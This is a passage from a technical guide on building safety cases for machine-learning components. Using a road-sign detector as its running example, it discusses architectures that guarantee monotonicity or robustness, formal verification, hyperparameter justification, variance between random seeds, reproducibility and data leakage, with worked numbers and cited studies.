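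Claims about interpretability have the same weakness. For medical predictions that clinicians need to follow, Hawkins and colleagues suggest random forests as well as decision trees. A tree with at most four yes-or-no questions on any path has no more than 16 endpoints, and a doctor can follow any path through it. A random forest combines many trees, and 500 of that size have up to 8,000 endpoints. Both models are tree-based, but only the single tree is easy to follow. The team can check interpretability directly by asking clinicians to explain some of the finished model's decisions.

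### Guarantee by construction

Some architectures guarantee that a model has a particular property. Hawkins and colleagues describe a neural network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance from conditions such as temperature and rainfall. Testers try evenly spaced values and find that the network is safe at all but three points, but they don't know how it behaves between the points they tried. The choice of architecture can guarantee some of that behaviour in advance.

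Take a small network that predicts braking distance d in metres from speed s in metres per second and the wetness of the road w, from 0 (dry) to 1 (soaked). One property it should have is monotonicity: the prediction must never fall when speed or wetness rises. The network has two hidden neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, s − 5)
- h₂ = max(0, s + 10w − 15)
- d = 4 + h₁ + 2h₂

Every number that multiplies an input or a neuron is zero or positive. If s or w rises, the sums inside the brackets rise or stay the same. The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and never reverses the order of two numbers, so h₁ and h₂ can't fall. The output adds non-negative multiples of them, so d can't fall either. This argument doesn't depend on the constants −5, −15 and 4, and it works for any other non-negative weights and any number of layers. Developers can keep the weights non-negative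 by letting the training program adjust unrestricted numbers and using the squares of those numbers as the weights.

At 20 metres per second, the network predicts that the car needs 29 metres to stop on a dry road and 49 on a soaked one. At 25 metres per second on a soaked road, it predicts 64 metres. If the car can slow by only 4 metres per second every second on that surface, it needs 25² ÷ (2 × 4), or about 78 metres, so relying on the prediction would put it 14 metres past the stop line. The network's monotonic architecture guarantees that the predicted distance never falls as speed or wetness increases, but the accuracy of that distance depends on training and has to be checked by testing.

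The restriction can also prevent the network from learning the right answer. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that a network with non-negative weights and ReLU can represent only convex functions, whose curves never flatten as the input grows. If extra water matters less once a road is already wet, such a network can't follow the true curve. They prove that a team can get monotonicity without this limit, for example by using non-positive weights with ReLU in a network of at least four layers.

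Developers often use a penalty instead, leaving the weights unconstrained and adding a term to the loss that penalises the model whenever its prediction falls as speed rises. Sartor and colleagues point out that the penalty usually acts only at the training examples, so it guarantees nothing elsewhere, and that proving monotonicity afterwards can take a prohibitive amount of computation. A log entry about the penalty is process evidence because it records what the developers tried to achieve, whereas the built-in constraint gives product evidence. A reviewer can check that no weight in the finished model is negative and repeat the proof, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how careful or trustworthy the developers were.

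The development log therefore records the design decision for the safety case, but the proof belongs in the verification argument. Paterson and colleagues' Stage 5 pattern requires a team that relies on a formal proof to justify that the proved property captures the safety requirement (J5.2) and to show that the mathematical model represents the real model and its environment (G5.8). A team that leaves its proof under G4.5 could miss both obligations.

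### Limiting how far the output can move

Monotonicity is of little use for images, because no pixel should always make the label "stop sign" more likely as it gets brighter. Stability is more suitable. It means that a small change to the image can't change the label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) describes networks with this property. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if a change of size ε in the input never changes the output by more than L × ε. Here the size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

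The norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can multiply the size of a change in its input. Suppose a sign classifier has three layers with norms 2, 1.5 and 1, and ReLU between them. The first layer at most doubles a change, the second multiplies it by at most 1.5, and neither the third layer nor ReLU enlarges it. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3.

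This bound gives a certificate for each image. If "stop" scores 5.1 and the next-highest label scores 3.0, the margin is 2.1. The gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2 × L × ε, so with L = 3, the label can't change unless ε reaches 2.1 ÷ (√2 × 3), or about 0.5. Computing both scores takes only one run of the classifier on the image.

Multiplying norms can give a very loose bound on L in deep networks. With twenty layers of norm 1.5, the bound is about 3,300, and the same margin certifies a change of less than 0.0005. The real network is probably much less sensitive, because the input that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most. Designers therefore usually hold every layer to a constant of 1, so the product stays at 1 at any depth, and train the network to produce large margins.

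Networks designed to have a Lipschitz bound used to be small and weak. Most had no more than 32 million parameters, according to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Hu and colleagues scaled theirs to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on the large ImageNet dataset. They avoided attention because it has no simple Lipschitz bound. A team that chooses a transformer for its average robustness may therefore find it harder to guarantee robustness for each image.

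The certificate also covers less than it seems to. If colour values range from 0 to 1, making a whole high-definition frame slightly brighter changes more than six million of them. A change of total size 0.5 allows each value to move by only 0.0002, about a twentieth of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Shrinking the frame before classification helps, but fog still changes an image far more than the certificate allows. Hawkins and colleagues similarly point out that proofs for single images give a user little idea of how the model will behave in rain.

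Stability does not imply correctness either. If the classifier confidently labels a stop sign as a speed limit, the certificate guarantees the same wrong label for every nearby image. The usual proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the car's computer rounds its numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a certifier that bounds the rounding error separately, with little loss of certified accuracy on most of the models tested. Without such a step, the proof applies to a slightly different network from the one in the car, the kind of gap G5.8 is meant to expose.

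### When architecture decides whether proof is possible

A team can also try to prove a property after training, and the architecture largely determines whether that is feasible. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input through or returns zero. Once a verifier fixes the state of every neuron, the network becomes a linear formula that is easy to check, but 40 neurons have more than a trillion combinations of states. Good verifiers skip most of these combinations, but as Brau and colleagues note, the general problem is NP-complete, and the computation required can grow explosively with the size of the network. Faster verifiers use approximations and sometimes return "unknown".

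Engineers have verified small neural networks. Hawkins and colleagues cite a neural version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A solver established that it gave no inconsistent alerts in some regions of its input space. Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such methods did not yet scale to the deep networks used in many industrial applications.

Other architectures are very easy to verify. A reviewer can verify a decision tree by checking each of its endpoints. Over any range of conditions, the monotonic braking network gives its lowest prediction at the lowest speed and wetness, and its highest at the highest speed and wetness. Two calculations therefore prove that between 20 and 25 metres per second, on any road from dry to soaked, the prediction lies between 29 and 64 metres. Since the car may need 78 metres, the same calculations reveal the dangerous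 error without a road test.

A team can't choose a model on ease of verification alone, because a decision tree simple enough to check by hand won't find stop signs in photographs. But if the team picks a large detector in Stage 4, most of its Stage 5 evidence will come from testing, and it should record this consequence in the model development log.

### What an adequate entry would contain

For the road-sign detector, the entry "we chose YOLO because others have used it in self-driving cars" gives a precedent but leaves out both of its premises. A fuller entry, with invented results, might look like this:

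| Part of the entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 in every listed combination of weather, light and damage, at 30 frames a second on the car's computer |
| Precedent | Two earlier driving systems used YOLO. Both reports cover daylight only, and one describes missed signs beyond 60 metres. |
| Comparison | We trained YOLO, a two-stage detector and a transformer detector three times each, with equal tuning time. Their average scores on validation images in the worst conditions were 0.91, 0.92 and 0.87. |
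| Alternatives rejected | The two-stage detector ran at 12 frames a second. The transformer missed the required score. |
| Starting weights | From a truck system, release 4. We have its data description but not its development log. |
| Guarantees and proof | None by construction. The network is too large for complete verification, so we rely on testing. |
| Reasons to reconsider | A faster computer in the car, or verification failures on distant signs |

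Equal tuning time matters because developers can make almost any model they prefer perform best by tuning it much longer than the others. The comparison uses validation images so that the internal test images are reserved for testing the candidates.

A reviewer can use the rejected alternatives to test the stated reasons, because a reason that applies equally to every alternative can't explain the choice. For instance, the ability to extract features from images is a reason to prefer any of the three detectors in the table to a decision tree, but not to choose among them. Frame rate does distinguish the detectors, but it depends on the hardware. If the manufacturer installs a computer that runs the two-stage detector at 30 frames a second, the team's recorded reason for rejecting that higher-scoring model no longer applies.

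## Hyperparameters, random seeds and software tools

Once the developers have chosen a type of model, they set its hyperparameters and train it. Claim G4.6, that the model's parameters are appropriate for meeting the ML safety requirements, mainly concerns these hyperparameters. But Paterson and colleagues write of "the parameters obtained", which describes the model's weights better than its hyperparameters.

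Developers can give a reason for a learning rate of 0.001, but the finished detector doesn't use the learning rate. Whether it finds a stop sign in fog depends on its weights, which developers don't choose. Training uses the learning rate to set the weights, and the process is partly random. It usually starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, and a number called the random seed fixes both.

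Teams often have little justification for the hyperparameters they choose. According to Ashmore and colleagues, there is no clear consensus on how to tune them. Teams accept their software's defaults, follow the literature or their own experience, or use trial and error.

### Early stopping

In the sample early-stopping entry from Hawkins and colleagues, developers end training when the loss has stayed within a margin ε for 10 iterations. Suppose the validation loss, measured after each pass through the training data, falls from 0.52 to 0.33 and then stays between 0.320 and 0.325 for ten passes. Training ends there if ε is 0.01 but continues if ε is 0.001. "Iteration" also needs a definition, because it can mean a full pass or a single small batch of images. With 50,000 images in batches of 50, ten batches are 1% of a pass.

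This rule can miss the overfitting it is meant to prevent. If validation loss climbs steadily from 0.32 to 0.45 over ten passes, it never stays within 0.01, so training continues. A safer rule is to stop when validation loss has not improved for a set number of passes, and to keep the weights from the pass with the lowest loss.

Early stopping supports, at most, the claim that the detector will do about as well on new images as on similar validation images. It provides little evidence about performance in rare conditions. If one validation image in 200 shows dense fog, a rise of 0.5 in the average loss on those images would raise the overall loss by only 0.0025, well inside the margin.

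Early stopping can also affect how much models differ from one training run to the next. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reports 186 experiments, each run with 100 random seeds. For Autoformer, a model that forecasts measurements over time, the gap in average error between the best and worst runs grew from 0.088 after one pass through the training data to 0.269 after ten. The typical error also rose, so stopping early would have reduced both. But for ResNet20, an image classifier, the gap in accuracy shrank from 11 percentage points after 10 passes to 1.2 after 200, so stopping too soon would have left accuracy heavily dependent on the random seed.

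### Penalising neurons

In another sample entry, developers add a cost for each neuron, to get the simplest model that meets the safety requirements. Training then aims for a low value of

loss + λ × number of neurons,

where the developers choose λ. Suppose a network with 400 neurons has a loss of 0.210 and one with 250 has a loss of 0.216. With λ = 0.0001, the totals are 0.250 and 0.241, so the smaller network wins. With λ = 0.00001, they are 0.214 and 0.2185, and the larger one wins. The entry is incomplete without λ. It should also explain how the team reduced the number of neurons, because ordinary training changes weights in small steps and a small change in a weight leaves the count the same. The team has to train networks of several sizes and compare them, or use a method that removes neurons.

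A smaller network has less capacity to memorise noise, so it may overfit less. It is also easier to verify. Each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, so removing ten of them reduces the number of combinations a verifier might have to consider by a factor of 1,024.

However, the formula does not include any safety requirement. In the example with λ = 0.0001, removing 150 neurons lowers the size penalty by 0.015. If that raised the loss on the fog images by 1, the overall loss would rise by only 0.005, and the smaller network would still have the lower total. The developers have to test the network in fog to find out whether this happened. A smaller network also does not reliably give more consistent results between runs. Coakley and Gundersen found no significant relationship between size and consistency among image classifiers after correcting for the number of comparisons.

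### Searching for settings

Developers often set several hyperparameters together by running a search. In a grid search, they list a few values for each hyperparameter and train a model for every combination, so five learning rates and four values of λ need 20 training runs. In a random search, a program draws each value from a range the developers have chosen. Either way, the program keeps the combination with the best validation score.

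The choice of which hyperparameters to search can change a conclusion. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known comparison of training algorithms on an image classifier. They first searched over learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. Adam adapts its step size to each weight, and simpler algorithms that don't do this reached higher test accuracy. When the researchers also searched over a small constant in Adam's formula, the difference disappeared. The first result had looked statistically significant, but the significance test covered only the variation within one search range.

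Cooper and colleagues propose a strict standard for conclusions about which algorithm is better. They imagine a demon that can run any hyperparameter searches it likes within a fixed computing budget and delete some of the results before showing the rest. Under this standard, researchers should accept a conclusion only if the demon could not have used the same budget to persuade them of the opposite. Cooper and colleagues prove that a modified random search can meet the standard, though it guarantees only that the conclusions are consistent, not that they are correct.

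In a safety case, a narrow hyperparameter search mostly puts comparisons at risk. If the road-sign detector scores 0.92 against a requirement of 0.90, that result still holds even if a better setting exists outside the search range. But the team may have rejected another detector because it scored lower, or kept mix-up because it seemed to help, and a wider search could reverse either finding. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) recommends that researchers explain how they chose their search ranges. The development log should also include abandoned searches, since omitting them has the same effect as deliberately deleting them. If the best learning rate was the highest one tried, a reviewer should ask how the model performs at higher rates.

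### One recipe, many models

Suppose the team has justified all these choices. The choices, the type of model and the data make up a recipe, which is everything the team fixes before training except the random seed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) investigates how much models from the same recipe can differ.

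They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger pretrained model, changing the seed and the method of setting the new starting weights. They tested every model on ordinary images and several kinds of harder ones. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

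| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models' scores varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated images were roughly normally distributed, about one model in 20 scored below 15% or above 24%. Scores on ordinary images correlated only weakly with scores on the corrupted images, so they gave little indication of which models would score this low or high.

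D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. For instance, a detector could recognise stop signs in clear photographs by their red colour or by their eight sides. Both methods score the same, so nothing in training favours either, and the random seed may determine which one the detector learns. A detector that relies on colour could fail under orange street lighting. A fault in the data, such as mislabelled signs, would instead tend to produce the same error in every model.

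They found the same problem in medical models. Ten models for detecting eye disease differed only in the random starting weights for their final training. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual results) on the four familiar camera types, but clearly differed on the new one. The evidence from a skin-disease model was weaker because, although accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, small samples could explain the difference for most of them.

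### What later studies found

On ordinary images, the seed matters even less than the table suggests, because two models can get different scores on a particular test set even if they would do equally well on an unlimited supply of similar images. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this test-set noise from real differences between models. The estimated standard deviation in the true error rate was 0.52 percentage points after four passes through the data and 0.033 after 64. The seed therefore makes little difference to a fully trained detector, as long as the car meets only conditions like those in the training images.

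The random seed can affect robustness far more than accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. Accuracy averaged 99.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. Le and Cao then used a verifier to try to prove, for each of 100 test images, that no change of up to 0.007 in each pixel could alter the network's answer. The proof succeeded for an average of 54% of images, with a standard deviation of 29 points, and the best and worst networks were 83 points apart.

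The method partly explains the contrast. Le and Cao stopped training when a network reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set, so the accuracies were bound to be close. The verifier also had only five minutes per image, so some networks may simply have been harder to verify. Even so, a team that planned to rely on such proofs could fail to get most of them because of the seed it used.

Choosing the best seed may not solve this. When Le and Cao split the 100 images in half, the digit networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. For networks that detected frost in photographs of Mars, the correlation between performance on the two halves was as low as 0.31.

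Coakley and Gundersen ran each experiment 100 times, which also makes rare failures visible. They counted a run as unusually bad if its result was worse than the middle half of the results by more than one and a half times the width of that half. A normal distribution would give about 0.35 such runs in every hundred. Image classifiers averaged 1.0 and forecasting models 2.8. At the latter rate, a team that trained five models would have only a 13% chance of seeing a bad run. Image classifiers with high average accuracy did not always have a narrow spread of results.

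The spread between seeds also weakens the comparisons that developers use to justify their choices. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, studied claims that one medical imaging method beats another. Suppose each method's score has a standard deviation of one point between seeds. If a team trains one model with each method, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, before counting uncertainty from the test images. By the usual 5% standard, a lead of less than about 2.3 points is unconvincing however many images the team tests. In the paper's simulations, which included the uncertainty from the test images, a lead had to exceed three points to be convincing.

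If the road-sign team trains each detector three times, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 0.8 points. A lead of 0.92 over 0.91 could still easily be chance, but a lead of 0.92 over 0.87 is unlikely to be.

### Libraries and hardware

Fixing the random seed doesn't always make training repeatable. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. A graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of additions in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run. Software libraries may also time several methods for the same calculation and use the fastest, which can differ between runs.

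These differences are tiny, but training can magnify them. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) showed that very small changes early in training reliably send otherwise identical runs towards different weights, and that this sensitivity fades quickly as training continues. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that variation from low-level libraries can matter as much as a new set of starting weights.

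Pham, Qian and colleagues measured the effect in 2,304 training runs for *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020). In one experiment, they trained an image classifier 16 times with the same seeds, data, software and GPU model. Accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. On pictures of camels it ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, the largest gap for any class in the study's fixed-seed runs. The test set had only 21 camel pictures, of which the worst model recognised 8 and the best 19. The models clearly differed on these pictures, but 21 is too few to show how much they would differ on camels in general.

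Overall scores can hide such differences. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that variation from hardware and libraries barely changed overall accuracy but affected particular classes and groups much more. In a set of celebrity photographs, results varied most for men and older people, who had the fewest positive examples in the data. By analogy, a team working on road-sign recognition should expect the largest differences on rare cases such as obscured signs in fog.

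Many developers may not know to record any of this. Of the 901 researchers and practitioners who answered a survey by Pham and colleagues, 84% were unaware of variation from software and hardware or unsure whether it existed.

Under G4.7, developers have to justify their choice of tool chain, the software used to build and train the model. Random variation and software faults are both concerns. Stanford DAWN's *Deep Learning Pitfalls Encountered while Developing DAWNBench* (2018) describes a popular framework whose own high-performance ResNet example had a bug that reduced accuracy by 5%. A team that didn't know the published accuracy could have blamed its data or settings. A framework's popularity is therefore a weak justification. A better one is that the team reproduced a published result with the same installation before training its own detector.

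Developers can remove most random variation by fixing every seed and allowing only deterministic operations. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this makes training repeatable on a given platform and software release, but generally not bit for bit across different GPU designs or framework versions. Developers therefore need to log the exact software versions and hardware. Zhuang and colleagues also found that determinism can add up to 746% to training time, which would extend a two-day run to about 17 days.

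Repeatable training lets a team recreate a faulty detector exactly, which helps them investigate the fault. It does not make the detector safer, because if a seed produces a detector that misses signs in fog, deterministic software will produce the same detector every time the training is repeated with that seed.

### What a good recipe can't establish

These findings lead to an argument against relying on G4.6:

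1. The development log describes and justifies a recipe.
2. The same recipe can produce some models that meet a safety requirement and others that don't.
3. The log entries would be the same for both kinds of model, apart from the seed and other accidents of the run, and nobody can give a safety reason for preferring one seed to another.
4. The entries therefore can't establish which kind of model the team has.

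The second premise is the most open to dispute. Variation between seeds affects safety only if some models meet the requirement and others don't. All of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 models did badly on pixelated images, so none would have met a demanding requirement.

Suppose detectors from one recipe average 0.92 in dense fog, where the requirement is 0.90, and their scores are normally distributed. If the standard deviation is 0.002, practically all of them pass. If it is 0.01, about one in 44 fails, and if it is 0.03, one in four fails. So the premise may hold for some recipes but not others. A team can check by measuring the spread, but AMLAS does not require this.

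The recipe still has some value as evidence under this argument. A team is more likely to get a safe detector from a recipe that produces safe models 98% of the time than from one that does so 60% of the time. But the sample log entries contain no such percentage, only reasons for thinking the recipe is good.

Internal testing and verification can establish whether the detector works in the conditions the team tests, because they are carried out on the detector itself. The road-sign requirement covers 1,728 combinations of weather, light and damage, which include many of the conditions in which seeds might matter. The training recipe matters most for conditions that aren't covered, such as a dirty lens. For those, the team would have to rely on the log for confidence in the particular detector, but they can't tell a good model from a bad one by its log entries.

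### Justifying the recipe as a distribution

A good response is for developers to train many models with the same settings, test them all and report how much the results vary. G4.6 would then be a claim about how often these settings produce an acceptable model, which developers could support with measurements.

The number of models tested determines how strong the claim can be. If a share p of a recipe's models would fail a test, the chance that n independently trained models all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible after n passes.

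| Models trained, all passing | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the road-sign detector takes two days to train on eight GPUs at $2 per GPU per hour, one run costs $768 and 59 runs cost about $45,000, plus the cost of testing each model. A car manufacturer could afford that, but would have to pay it again whenever it changed the training recipe in a way that might alter the spread. Few teams could afford even ten runs of a model that costs $1 million to train.

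Developers can learn more from fewer runs by using the scores themselves. If ten detectors have a mean score of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 0.005, the limit of 0.90 is six standard deviations below the mean. But this method assumes that scores far from the mean still follow a normal distribution. Coakley and Gundersen found significant departures from normality in 59 of 94 sets of forecasting results and 12 of 28 sets for image classification.

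A handful of training runs leaves room for many exceptions, but it is more persuasive when the network's architecture also gives a reason to expect the result. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares an ordinary network with one whose architecture builds in the effect of rotation. Both controlled a task in which an object has to reach a target orientation. In five pairs of training runs, the ordinary network's error rose by 4.5 to 15.2 degrees on orientations absent from training, while the other network's error never rose by more than 0.3 degrees. This pattern should continue in further runs because the second network's architecture accounts for rotation.

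A measured spread is especially useful when the team retrains its detector, for example after adding new images. If the change is small, the earlier results suggest how likely the new model is to pass. They are less informative about the model already in the car. If all 59 models do well in the tested conditions, a reviewer has some reason to expect similar consistency in untested conditions, but the models may share a fault that no test has exposed.

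The team can also reduce the spread by averaging the outputs of several models. In one set of results that Sanchez and colleagues collected, on finding cancer in lymph nodes, this cut the standard deviation between runs from 0.024 to 0.005. But the car's computer would have to run several detectors on every frame, and averaging would not remove an error that they all make.

With this evidence, an entry for G4.6 might read: "We trained 20 detectors with this recipe. In dense fog they averaged 0.921, with a standard deviation of 0.006, and the lowest scored 0.909." If the lowest had scored 0.88, the entry would have counted against the claim.

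## Using the development data without leakage

A test score for the road-sign detector is informative only if the test images are new to it. Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches model development by any route and inflates the score. Hawkins and colleagues use the term once in Stage 4, in a footnote that describes it as giving the development process a view of the internal test data. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model* requires test data to be disjoint from the learning data. A team can comply with both and still have serious leakage, because consecutive video frames of the same sign count as different images and can be split between the learning and test data.

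The data generation log describes how the team created the three data sets in Stage 3, and the development log covers how the developers split the development data into training and validation images in Stage 4. The learning argument cites only the development log, so a reviewer who wants to know whether the internal test images were new has to consult the data generation log, which belongs to a different argument. Developers could fix this by citing the data generation log in J4.1, their justification for relying on the internal test results.

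### What developers do with the data

Developers might train on 80% of the development images and validate on the rest, but they first have to decide whether to divide single images or groups of related ones. A camera records the same sign many times as the car approaches it, so Ruhr University Bochum's *GTSRB dataset*, a public collection of more than 50,000 German road-sign images, groups its training images into tracks of 30, each showing one physical sign. A team can assign each track entirely to training or validation. If nobody has marked which images show the same sign, the team can group them by location instead. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) clustered images taken within 50 metres of each other and assigned whole clusters to training or testing.

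The development log should record the unit by which the data were split, the rule for splitting them and the resulting lists of files. If developers split the data by individual image, the validation loss can keep falling while the detector memorises particular signs, so early stopping comes too late. This makes the detector worse, whereas leakage into the internal test data hides a detector's poor performance.

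Cross-validation also needs each sign kept whole within one part of the data. It makes scores look more certain than they are. With five parts, any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their data, so the five scores are not independent. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, checked the usual 95% confidence interval on about 1,800 tabular datasets and found that it contained the model's score on a large held-out sample only 55% of the time. Developers should log how they calculated any interval. They should also log which model they kept, because teams often retrain on all the development data afterwards, and the cross-validation scores come from other models trained by the same method.

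Developers who use leave-one-out cross-validation have to define "one" in the log. Leaving out a single frame keeps 29 others of the same sign in training, so they should leave out one sign at a time. For 1,000 signs, that takes 1,000 training runs, which is practical for a decision tree but not for a large detector.

Augmentation means adding altered copies of existing images, such as copies with artificial fog or a slight rotation. Some alterations make the label wrong. For example, the mirror image of a "turn left" sign is a "turn right" sign. Developers should record each alteration and its range, why the label still holds, and whether they divided the data before augmenting it.

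Resampling changes how often each class appears. In the example from Paterson and colleagues, the road-sign team has too many images of speed-limit signs and discards some (undersampling). A team can also repeat images of rare signs (oversampling), but if it does this before splitting the data, copies of the same image end up on both sides of the split.

Resampling the test images can distort a score even without leakage. Suppose a detector finds 950 of 1,000 stop signs and mistakes 1% of speed-limit signs for stop signs. On a balanced test with 1,000 of each, it makes 10 mistakes of this kind, and 99% of its stop-sign detections are correct. On roads with 20 speed-limit signs for every stop sign, it makes 200 of these mistakes for the same 950 correct detections, so only 83% of its stop-sign detections are correct. The log should therefore record the class counts before and after resampling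 for each set.

### Four kinds of leakage

Suppose the team has 30 near-duplicate frames of each of 1,000 signs and picks 20% of the 30,000 images at random for internal testing. For an average test image, about 23 of the other 29 frames of the same sign are in the development data. The chance that none are is 0.2²⁹, effectively zero. Suppose also that the detector finds a sign in 98% of frames if it has trained on other frames of that sign, and in 85% if it has not.

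| How the team chose the test images | Frames in which the detector finds the sign | Result against the 95% requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Single frames at random | 98% | Pass |
| Whole signs at random | 85% | Fail |

The detector would miss 15% of frames on new roads, seven and a half times the 2% it missed in the leaked test. Even partial leakage can change the verdict. If a share q of the test images shows familiar signs, the score is 85 + 13q per cent, which reaches 95% when q is about 77%.

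Splitting by sign also shows how small the test is, because the 6,000 test frames come from only 200 signs. If the detector tends to either find a sign in all its frames or miss it in all of them, the margin of error is about five percentage points, compared with one point for 6,000 unrelated images.

Developers often rescale their data, for instance by subtracting the average brightness. If 24,000 development images have an average brightness of 100 and 6,000 test images average 90, a team that averages over all the images subtracts 98 instead of 100. The two-point difference comes from the test images, but it contains no information about their labels.

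Imputation, which means filling in missing values, can reveal much more. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a team predicts heart disease from records that often lack a blood pressure reading, and estimates the missing readings from age with a formula fitted only to the training set. Suppose a less careful team instead fills each gap with the average for patients with the same diagnosis, 150 for those with heart disease and 120 for the rest. Every imputed value in the test set then reveals the diagnosis. If 30% of the test records lack a reading and the model is right about 80% of the others, it scores 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80 = 86%. If 80% lack a reading, it scores 96%. Nobody could fill the gaps this way in a clinic, where the diagnosis is not yet known.

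Hawkins and colleagues also describe a classifier for chest X-rays that must cope with rotations of up to 15 degrees. They suggest rotating each collected image in steps of one degree, but do not specify whether the team should split the data first. Rotating in both directions gives 31 versions of each X-ray, including the original. Most of these versions have two neighbours that differ from them by one degree. If the team then assigns 20% of all versions to the test set at random, the chance that both neighbours of such a test image are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so 96% of these test images have an almost identical copy in the development data.

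Leakage can occur when a feature reveals the label. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the condition, 38 of them take the drugs, and none of the other 60 do. A model that uses only this feature classifies 98 of the 100 patients correctly, but it would find no cases among new patients who have not yet seen a doctor.

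Images can contain such clues too. In the guidance's example of hazardous and safe driving scenes, the simulated images include a higher proportion of hazards. If 90% of the hazardous images and 10% of the safe ones are simulated, a model that detects only the simulator's artefacts is 90% accurate. On a real road it would label everything safe. Splitting the data differently would not help, because the artefacts appear in every part of it.

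### How common leakage is, and how much it matters

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews in which researchers had looked for errors in their own fields' use of machine learning. All 22 reported leakage, with 294 affected papers across 17 fields. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These totals include only fields where somebody looked, so they don't give an overall rate. The rates in individual reviews vary widely. One neuroimaging review found errors in 18 of 122 papers, and a review of legal research found them in 156 of 171.

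Kapoor and Narayanan also examined 12 papers on predicting civil war with shared code and data. Four had leakage, and they were the only four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Correcting the leakage eliminated the advantage in three papers and shrank it from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the fourth. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In one of the four papers, the researchers had imputed missing values in the training and test data together.

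Roth measured the effects of different kinds of leakage by running correct and leaky procedures on the same 2,047 tabular datasets. Fitting the scaler on all the data, the standard textbook example of leakage, made practically no difference to AUC. Oversampling before the split raised AUC by 0.247 on samples of 50 records and by 0.069 on samples of 2,000. Choosing the best of ten models by their test scores raised it by 0.040. A reviewer with limited time should therefore ask about copied records and model selection before asking about scaling. Roth leaves open whether effects of this size also occur with images, where records are often related.

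Studies of images show that the effect of related data varies greatly. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (2026) compares ways of splitting two collections of cervical cell images, many of which come from the same larger image or slide. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) tests models that separate the surface colours in video frames from the lighting. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) studies models that plan a car's path from camera images. In the benchmark it examines, 89.6% of test scenes were within four metres of a training scene.

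| Study | What the two sides shared | Score with sharing | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Cell Crops Share a Parent*, first collection | Larger image | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| *When Cell Crops Share a Parent*, second collection | Slide | 90.5% | 78.4% |
| *The frame-level leakage trap* | Scene | 17.65 decibels | 16.16 decibels |
| Poh and colleagues, DiffusionDrive model | Place | 87.5 out of 100 | 81.4 out of 100 |

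The video study also tried training on the earlier part of each scene and testing on the later part. Compared with a random split, this removed only a quarter of the inflation, because characters, materials and lighting persist through a scene.

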